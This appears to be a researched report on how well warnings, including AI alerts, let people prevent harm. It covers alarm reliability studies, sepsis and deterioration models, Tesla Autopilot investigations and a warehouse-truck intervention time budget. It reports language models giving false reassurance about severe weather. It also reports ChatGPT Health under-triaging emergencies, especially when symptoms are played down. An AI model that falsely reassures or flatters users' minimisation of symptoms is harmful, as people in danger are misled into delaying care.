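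The share of hazards that had a warning with at least the required lead time, counting hazards without any warning as failures, is a better measure than average lead time. An average can look good even when some warnings come dangerously late. For example, a monitor that warns 9 seconds ahead in 70 cases and 1 second ahead in 30 has a better average, 6.6 seconds, than one that always warns 6 seconds ahead, but 30 of its warnings come too late for a supervisor who needs 5 seconds.

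Xu and Sankar report only a mean for each setting. The 95% interval for the 2% setting, 1.30 to 2.08 seconds, describes the uncertainty of that mean, not the spread of individual warning times. They also measure warning time only until the vehicle comes into view, so the driver has somewhat longer before any collision.

People may not use all the extra time an earlier warning gives them. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to indicate as quickly as possible whether the hazard was on the left or the right. On average, they responded 289 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep sounded at its onset, and 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep sounded 500 milliseconds earlier, a gain of only 212 milliseconds.

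### How people respond to unreliable warnings

A warning can be worth acting on even if it is usually false. If c is the cost of acting needlessly and h is the harm that acting on a real warning prevents, acting is worthwhile when

$$PPV \times h > (1 - PPV) \times c$$

If a warning has a 4.5% chance of being real, the supervisor should stop the truck if hitting a worker is more than 21 times as bad as a needless stop. It obviously is, unless the truck would stop somewhere dangerous. But few people would patiently respond to 25 warnings an hour when only one of them is real.

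Research on hazard warnings follows the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer in distinguishing compliance from reliance. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes compliance as the response to an alarm and reliance as the operator's state while the system is silent. For example, a supervisor who stops the truck at every alert is highly compliant, while one who reads emails until an alert comes is highly reliant.

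In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system showed a red light for containers it judged faulty and a green light for the rest. The students had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container, could not check whether the light was right, and had to do sums at the same time. For every group, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were faulty, which ranged from about 5% to 82%. As a result, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% across the groups.

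When at least 70% of the alarms were real, the students eventually responded to almost all of them. When 10% were real, they responded to about 16%. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alarms was a sensible strategy in the experiment, where students lost two points for either kind of wrong decision, but it would be dangerous when the alarms warn of people in front of trucks.

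The students rarely overrode the green light, even in a group where more than a quarter of the green lights were wrong. The truck's supervisor has much better reason to trust the monitor's silence, which is right 99.995% of the time. But that is mostly because hazards are rare, and a monitor that never gave a warning would still be right 99.9% of the time. If the supervisor stops watching trucks that have no warning, nobody will notice the 5% of hazards that the monitor misses.

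In further experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check alarms against other data ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. Adding another task made them ignore more alarms again. A supervisor with clear video may therefore tolerate more false alarms than one without it, but perhaps not while handling several trucks.

Meyer's theory suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduce both. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of 40 trials without a failure. The other group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32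 of 40 failures.

| Group | Average response time to a failure with a true alarm |
|---|---|
| No alarm system | 0.91 s (all failures) |
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 s |
| Alarm with many misses | 0.37 s |
| Alarm with many false alarms | 1.69 s |

The students with many false alarms responded more slowly than those with no alarm, probably because they double-checked. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while their alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge even though, for them, silence always meant that nothing was wrong. The groups were small and an 80% false alarm rate is extreme. Still, 56% of those alarms were real, a much higher share than the truck's 4.5%.

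Song and Wolfe's results are more discouraging. In their first experiment, every beep announced a real hazard. In their second, with 48 drivers, either 20% or 50% of the beeps were false, and the drivers detected hazards no faster with beeps than without them. This may partly be because the task was easy, as the drivers located 93% of the hazards correctly. They could also see the road, whereas the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had only the light to inform them. A warning probably has more influence when the receiver has no other information, as when glare has blinded the truck's camera.

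Schuler's meta-analysis of such experiments confirms that people comply with alarms more when more of them are real, and rely on silence more when it is more trustworthy. He also describes a common benchmark by Wickens and Dixon, who combined results from 20 studies and found that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The truck's monitor is right 98% of the time, well above the benchmark, despite its false alarms. But the benchmark is a poor guide for rare hazards, because experiments usually contain far more hazards than real work does.

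### Graded warnings

A graded or "likelihood" alarm shows how probable a hazard is, for example red for probable and yellow for possible. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems by testing 44 students in a similar simulated plant. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

| System | Alert | Alerts that were real | Alerts the students responded to |
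|---|---|---|---|
| One level of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The graded systems led to fewer needless repairs but didn't significantly reduce missed faults. With two levels, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts were real. The students ignored 40 and couldn't tell which were real, so they probably missed about 12 faults. With three levels, they treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a simple alarm with a higher threshold might therefore have worked just as well.

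Graded warnings can also make people worse at judging danger. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 people searched images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated detector. When the detector was 90% accurate, people told dangerous and harmless bags apart less well with graded messages than with a plain "Danger" or "Safe", and less well than the detector did alone. Only six people used the detector at that accuracy, so the result is tentative. A yellow alert could make the truck slow down automatically, so that safety wouldn't depend on the supervisor taking the alert seriously.

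### How many warnings one person can handle

Process plants such as refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. Their main references are the standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide also known as EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, both put the most an operator can manage over the long term at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. ABB cites a stricter EEMUA figure of less than one every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson lists typical targets, together with limits beyond which a plant should take action:

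| Measure | Target | Action limit | The 20 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 | 25 |
| Average alarms per operator in 10 minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 | About 4 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% | 0.4% if the warnings are independent |

At 12 warnings an hour, the supervisor could look after only nine trucks. The last row looks better than it should, because the warnings won't be independent. Low sun can blind several trucks at once, and a radio failure could set off 20 warnings together. That would be an alarm flood, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. One message, "radio network down, all trucks stopped", would be much more useful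 than 20 separate ones.

These limits are reasonable starting points, but they come largely from the experience of companies on the committees rather than from measurements of human attention. They may also be too generous for the warehouse. Even two alarms in ten minutes may be unmanageable if they come two seconds apart and each requires a response within five seconds.

Priorities help an operator choose between alarms. Emerson's table gives a suggested split of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, sets priority by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A threat of death within moments has high priority, while minor discomfort that develops slowly may not need an alarm. Unlike a likelihood alarm, this priority does not show how likely the hazard is, so an urgent medical alarm may still be false.

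### What a warning should contain

IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. "Image quality low" is therefore a poor alarm, because the supervisor has to work out what it means and what to do. "Truck 7 cannot see ahead: stop it" gives both the hazard and the action. It is also more accurate than "person ahead", because the monitor has detected only glare.

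More specific warnings can help people respond, but they can do harm when they are wrong. Song and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which a visual cue marked the location of a road hazard. Only half of the cues were correct. Those still helped drivers find the hazard faster, but the wrong ones drastically reduced accuracy. If the monitor cannot reliably locate the danger, it is safer to stop the truck than to direct the supervisor's attention to one side of the aisle.

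What a system tells people matters even when it gives no warning. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested language models on real cases in which the US National Weather Service had issued an alert. Without access to the alert data, the models gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases. They described calm conditions or wrote that there was no immediate threat, though they never denied that an alert existed. With a working data feed, they gave false reassurance in none of 66 cases. The truck's display could mislead in the same way if it showed green both when the path is clear and when the monitor has stopped working. It needs a separate "not checked" signal, and the truck should slow down or stop when that signal appears.

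## How well have AI hazard warnings worked in use?

A warning prevents harm only if it comes in time, somebody acts on it and the action helps. Hospitals offer the best evidence on all three, because they have used AI alerts for years and record what happens to each patient. The steps multiply:

$$\text{harms prevented} = N \times s \times r \times e$$

The number of harms an alert prevents is N × s × r × e, where N is the number of hazards, s is the share that get a timely warning, r is the share of those warnings that lead somebody to do something they wouldn't have done anyway, and e is the share of those actions that prevent the harm. Suppose one alert gives timely warning of 80 out of 100 hazards, but staff act on only a quarter of the warnings and one action in five prevents the harm. That alert prevents 4 harms. A second alert that warns of only 40 hazards prevents 6 if staff act on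 three quarters of its warnings and the same share of actions succeed. A study that measures only s would wrongly rank the first alert higher.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so an automatic warning could help. In 2018 Epic, a major US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

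Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured an AUC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These rates imply more than 1,700 missed cases and more than 6,000 false alerts.

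Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides were partly measuring different things, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which record that a patient had sepsis but not when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis too imprecise to help hospitals or patients. That criticism is decisive for a warning, because nobody can calculate its lead time without knowing when the hazard began.

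### Alerts that come after treatment

Even when the starting time of a condition is precise, an alert can be counted as early although it came after clinicians had acted. Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 p.m. that a patient is feverish and confused. At 2:15 a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, the model's score rises, and the alert appears at 2:30. At 5:00 a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The alert is credited with a lead time of two and a half hours, but it came 15 minutes after the doctor's order.

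The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its warnings could depend on clinicians having already suspected an infection. Similarly, a truck monitor that sounded the horn whenever the supervisor pressed the stop button would appear to detect hazards well, even though the supervisor had already noticed them.

The effect on the usual measures can be large. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and the model also gives 240 false alerts.

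| When the alert appears | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Before clinicians suspect sepsis | 20 |
| After they start treatment, but before the formal criteria are met | 40 |
| Later or never | 40 |

By the formal criteria, the model detected 60% of cases, and 20% of its alerts were correct. But it gave clinicians new information in only 20% of cases and in fewer than 7% of its alerts.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked for this in the records of about 77,000 adults at Michigan. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.62 when they used its scores up to the moment each patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes,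 perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis.

According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model. Both could be right, because a late alert might still help if it reminds a busy team to give antibiotics that a doctor ordered an hour ago. But the alert would then be working as a reminder, and a hospital could get the same benefit by setting a timer on the order.

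### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned model that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The study also measured the model against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test). This comparison matters because the new model's inputs still include medication records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

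The threshold at each site was set so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so patients who met the sepsis criteria before then were left out. The fourth column includes those patients.

| Site | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught | Median lead before formal criteria | Median lead before clinicians acted |
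|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 30% | 42% | 7.3 h | 7.1 h |
| Oregon | 26% | 15% | 51% | 10.3 h | 3.4 h |
| Emory | 25% | 10% | 54% | 1.9 h | 1.4 h |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 20% | 48% | 4.2 h | 3.2 h |

The new model is clearly better. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against clinicians' first action, so its alerts don't just follow what clinicians do. The lead times cover only the cases the model caught, so they are less reassuring than they look. In a quarter of those cases in Oregon, the alert came practically no earlier than the clinicians' first action.

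It is also unclear how early a warning needs to come. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7 hours before the formal criteria were met. By that standard, a typical alert at MetroHealth came almost 3 hours late. But the survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians probably spot sepsis sooner in a short case description than on a busy ward.

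Alert burden remains a serious problem. The sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and only one in every 21 to 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but most of the rest are false.

Clinicians' behaviour also affects which alerts count as correct. The formal criteria require a culture and antibiotics, so if staff ignore a correct alert and never treat the patient, the alert counts as a false alarm. A false alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, and could then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the model, so the second effect was probably small.

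They did not measure whether the alerts changed treatment or saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

Only 3 of the 11 studies of machine-learned sepsis alerts in the 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* examined the alerts' effects in real care.

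The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials in emergency care. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, an alert in the patient's record also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In the other trial, in Thailand, the model was very accurate (AUC 0.93), but its alert reduced the median time only from 50 to 46 minutes. The Thai staff were already fast, so even an excellent warning could save little time.

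The best-known mortality figure comes from TREWS, an alert system that monitored about 590,000 patients in five US hospitals. When clinicians responded to an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. The comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may respond more slowly when they are overwhelmed or when a case is confusing. Those patients might do worse with any alert system.

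A large trial of a simpler sepsis alert, based on fixed rules instead of AI, illustrates that randomisation doesn't remove every difficulty. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced the alert in stages on 45 hospital wards with about 60,000 patients. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

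The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Critical Care Reviews gives in-hospital mortality as 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without, yet after statistical adjustment the risk was 15% lower with screening. A trial like this needs adjustment because the wards switched to screening at different times and the COVID-19 pandemic came in between, but the whole benefit therefore depends on the adjustment being right.

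### A weak alert with a strong response

Other alerts warn of serious decline from any cause. Their record as predictors is mixed. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores across 362,926 stays at seven hospitals. They tested how well each score predicted death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The table gives their results for two of the AI scores, eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index.

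| Score | Threshold | Alerts that were real | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Moderate risk | 17.3% | 20–31 h |
| eCART | High risk | 23.3% | 11 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Moderate risk | 6.3% | 31 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | High risk | 14.5% | 1 h |

These median lead times are less misleading than most, because Edelson and colleagues counted every missed patient as a lead time of zero. The Epic index had the smallest share of true alerts at both thresholds, and it did worse overall than NEWS, a score that nurses can calculate by hand.

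Some of the alerts counted as false may have been correct. Nurses at four of the seven hospitals received mobile alerts during the study, and if a nurse acted on an alert and prevented a decline, that alert would count as false. Any evaluation of a warning in live use has this problem. If the truck's supervisor stops it every time the horn sounds, there will be no collisions to show which warnings were correct.

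Even so, one of the most encouraging results so far involves the Epic index. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) introduced it in 11 of its New Jersey hospitals. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the system automatically notifies the rapid response team, critical care specialists who can start treatment at the bedside. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The teams attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

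This was a before-and-after study, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures, but after adjustment for patients' risk the reduction was 18%, or roughly 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The teams made about 12 extra visits per 100 stays. About one in four of those visits would have had to save a life to explain the result on their own, which seems too many.

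Some of the difference could come from earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway, or from staff training, which the researchers credit along with the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". The hospital group's announcement gives neither the share of alerts that were real nor their lead time, so it is impossible to tell whether the index predicted better there than in Edelson and colleagues' hospitals. The alerts may have helped even without better prediction, because they went straight to people with the skill and authority to act.

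The clearest success comes from a randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. An AI model examined patients' electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted staff to those at high risk. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes when staff received the alerts, compared with 2.4% when they didn't. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the reduction in risk runs from 44% to 99%, and cardiac death was a secondary outcome. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which could plausibly explain how the alerts reduced deaths.

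More evidence of this quality may come from a randomised trial in several South Korean hospitals, which has no results yet. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for the trial.

### Emergency triage by chatbot

Hospital alerts go to professionals who can examine the patient, but a consumer chatbot warns the patient directly, who is often at home with nobody to ask. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which tested how well the chatbot recognises emergencies.

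AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a study that presented 60 case descriptions written by clinicians under 16 conditions each, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook ones such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to seek medical care within 24 to 48 hours. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did better with cases of intermediate urgency.

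It got 52% of emergencies and 65% of non-urgent cases wrong, so the 48% and 35% that some summaries give as its error rates are evidently the shares it got right.

ChatGPT was also more likely to give less urgent advice when the description played down the symptoms. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), this multiplied the odds of such advice by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because people who play down their symptoms most need to be contradicted.

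ChatGPT Health's messages directing suicidal users to crisis help were also unreliable. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that they sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but failed to appear in higher-risk ones. Changing the risk threshold for showing the messages wouldn't fix this if the system rates lower-risk cases as more serious than higher-risk ones.

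The test covers the product as it was in early 2026, and written cases differ from real conversations, in which a user might mention more or less. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so they provide less evidence than responses to 960 separate cases would. The test also did not measure how many real users have an emergency or what they do with the advice. If 1 in 100 users with symptoms had an emergency, a 52% miss rate would mean about 5 underestimated emergencies per 1,000 such users.

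One peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* thought the tendency towards the middle probably came from the training data. This tendency is a poor policy for emergencies because a needless trip to hospital usually does much less harm than a day's delay. The person who receives the advice is also unlikely to notice the mistake.

### Tesla's Autopilot

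Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. The car is supposed to detect when the driver stops paying attention and give a warning. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. It widened the investigation in June 2022 (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022).

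NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes. For 109 of these crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long before the impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
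|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², must start braking about 2.1 seconds before they would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. With five seconds available, that leaves almost 3 seconds to notice the obstacle and press the pedal, so an attentive driver could probably have stopped in more than half of the crashes. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

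NHTSA found that many of these drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement. The warnings therefore had the wrong trigger, because a driver could satisfy the system without watching the road and then receive no warning that would have helped. In another 55 crashes, drivers appear to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the speed control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later.

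The investigation can't show how often the warnings worked, because it examined crashes and not the occasions when a warned driver looked up and braked. Tesla's own data can't show this either, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices go off. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, promising an update to improve the controls that keep drivers engaged. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another, described in its *RQ24009 Open Resume*, to find out whether the update worked. IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot probe intensifies* reported 20 more crashes since the update. One part of the update, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was not the default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off.

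The twenty crashes after the update show that it didn't completely solve the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. To find that out, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. It would also help to know whether hazards were still visible for five seconds or more before the later crashes, since a better attention warning should prevent crashes of that kind first.

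A separate investigation concerns Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, and a failure much like the warehouse truck's. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports nine crashes in which the system failed to detect that conditions had reduced visibility, or failed to alert the driver in time. NHTSA is concerned that the system may not warn drivers adequately when its cameras are impaired.

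## Can a person intervene in time?

Even a driver who gets a good warning can't prevent a crash if too little time is left or the car doesn't respond. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, sets two conditions for control. The system must show its state well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. Neither condition includes a deadline, so a system can meet both and still be impossible to stop before it hits someone.

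A controller can observe a system by requesting values from it, receiving signals from it or watching what it physically does. The supervisor in the distant office relies on the radio for all three. A colleague standing beside the truck can watch it directly and press the red button on its side, so both conditions may hold for the colleague when neither holds for the supervisor. An assessor therefore has to specify who is supposed to intervene and from where.

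A truck whose radio has failed is out of control in ISO/IEC's sense. Loss of control can also result from a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem. On a screen, the truck can still appear to be operating normally, because the last picture it sent may show an empty aisle. Testers should cut the radio link and measure how long the supervisor takes to notice the failure.

### Taking over control

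Before a controller can engage a set of control points, another controller may have to release them. ISO/IEC call this release disengagement, and disengagement and engagement together make up a transfer of control. A transfer doesn't by itself change what the machine does, so a supervisor who has just taken over a moving truck has not yet slowed it down.

If a fleet program is driving a truck and the supervisor wants to steer it around a spill, the program has to release the steering and the supervisor has to take it. If the program releases it too early, nobody is steering for a moment, and if it releases it too late, the truck may receive contradictory commands. The supervisor may also believe the transfer is complete when it isn't, so the transfer can include a confirmation.

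ISO/IEC count the time, space, energy and material used in controlling a system, along with the effects on its surroundings, and assess the transfer of control separately from the control itself. For example, at its normal speed the truck travels four metres in the two seconds it takes to read a confirmation box. That delay is acceptable before a detour but not before an emergency stop, which should work for any authorised person without a transfer.

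ISO/IEC TS 25058, which gives guidance on evaluating AI systems, lists four things under user controllability that testers can check for each control function. These checks suit the supervisor's stop command just as well.

| Property | What testers check | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The system carries out a correct instruction and stays in its current state after an incorrect one | Stops on "stop truck 7" and ignores a command meant for truck 8 |
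| Duration | How long the whole process or an important part of it takes | Time from the press of the button to the first braking |
| Reliability | The function behaves consistently, even during faults and unforeseen events | Still stops when testers overload the radio network |
| Number of operations | How many actions the controller has to carry out, counting every sub-process | Unlock the screen, select the truck, take control, confirm, stop: five |

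The correctness test needs an exception for emergencies. If interference garbles a stop command, the instruction the truck receives is incorrect, but a truck that stays in its current state will keep driving. Stopping is usually safer when the garbled command might have been "stop".

To test reliability, ISO/IEC suggest fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose. This is especially useful for a stop button, because people need it most when something else has already gone wrong. A button that works 1,000 times out of 1,000 on a truck with no other faults may still fail whenever the truck's computer freezes.

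The number of operations is easy to count and directly affects how long an intervention takes. If each of the five actions takes 0.8 seconds, the supervisor spends 4 seconds on the screen alone, while pressing a single physical button would take less than one second. The four tests don't cover how long the supervisor needs to notice the danger and decide what to do.

### The time budget

An intervention has six steps: the system sends a warning, the person notices it, understands it and decides what to do, the command travels to the machine, and the machine responds. All six have to fit into the time left.

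In one example, the loaded truck brakes at 1 m/s², and the monitor warns the supervisor as soon as a person comes into view. The warning takes 0.2 seconds to reach the supervisor, who needs 5 seconds to respond with a command, which takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the truck.

| Step | Time | Distance at 2 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the screen | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
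| The supervisor notices it | 1.5 s | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| The supervisor understands the situation | 2.0 s | 4.0 m | 2.0 m |
| The supervisor decides and presses stop | 1.5 s | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| The command reaches the brakes | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| The truck brakes | 2 s or 1 s | 2.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Total | | 12.8 m | 5.9 m |

If a worker steps out from behind a stack of pallets 8 metres ahead of a truck moving at 2 m/s, the supervisor can't prevent a collision. The truck reaches the worker after 4 seconds, when the supervisor has only just understood the situation. At 1 m/s, the truck travels 5.9 metres before stopping, about 2 metres short of the worker.

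Better equipment would hardly help at the higher speed. With no radio delay at all, the truck would still need 12 metres, and even perfect brakes on top of that would only reduce this to 10. The supervisor's own time matters far more. If d is the distance at which the person comes into view, $t_w$ the time for the warning to arrive and $t_c$ the time for the command, the supervisor has at most

$$t_p = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} - t_w - t_c$$

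which is 2.6 seconds at 2 m/s and 7.1 seconds at 1 m/s. A supervisor who always took exactly 5 seconds could protect the worker at speeds up to about 1.3 m/s.

A designer can also gain time by making the truck slow down whenever it sends a warning. If it starts braking from 2 to 1 m/s the moment the worker appears, the supervisor has 6.6 seconds instead of 2.6. A false alarm then costs only a short slowdown, which the warehouse managers may accept more readily than a full stop. (An automatic stop would of course be safer still, as it needs only 3 metres.)

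### How much reaction times vary

The 5 seconds are an assumption, and real response times vary widely. The best evidence comes from studies of takeover, in which a driver resumes control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 people in a driving simulator under non-emergency conditions. With the automation switched on, the drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

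These times were substantially longer than those in earlier research, which had mostly tested urgent situations. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for using the mean or median time. Given the range, a car that allows 10 seconds could give the typical driver enough time but leave the slowest 15 seconds short.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

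People also took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment. The results may therefore overstate how quickly people take over in real use, where the last takeover may have been months ago. A warehouse that times its supervisor in ten drills on one afternoon will probably record faster takeovers than it would on an ordinary working day. The first drill is the most informative if it is unannounced.

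The average and the standard deviation of takeover times rose and fell together. So if a second screen makes supervisors slower on average, it probably makes their takeover times more variable too, and a fixed safety margin of, say, two seconds may no longer be enough. A margin proportional to the average would be more sensible.

Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, later set out the limits of this work in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). The meta-analysis used the average time from each study, so individual drivers could have taken much longer. Collisions are outliers in the distribution, so an average leaves out the cases a safety assessor is looking for. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, the comparisons between studies were correlational, and the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

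More recent work tries to measure whether a person is ready before the request comes. The technical specification *Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) covers cars whose drivers must supervise them constantly. It divides readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. The distinction is also useful for the warehouse supervisor, who may be available but not engaged because they are watching the wrong truck, or may be watching the right truck but not intend to intervene because they expect it to stop by itself. A camera that checks whether somebody is sitting at the desk measures only availability. The specification harmonises terms and offers a framework, but sets no technical requirements for driver monitoring.

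Takeover times for car drivers don't apply directly to the truck. A driver is already in the car and can see the road, while the supervisor has to interpret video. On the other hand, pressing a stop button is easier than steering a car. The warehouse should take its own measurements and keep all of them, not just the average.

Suppose the supervisor's median response time is 5 seconds, but the times follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution in which one response in twenty takes longer than 11.4 seconds. With the worker 8 metres ahead, the truck's speed then determines how often the supervisor intervenes in time.

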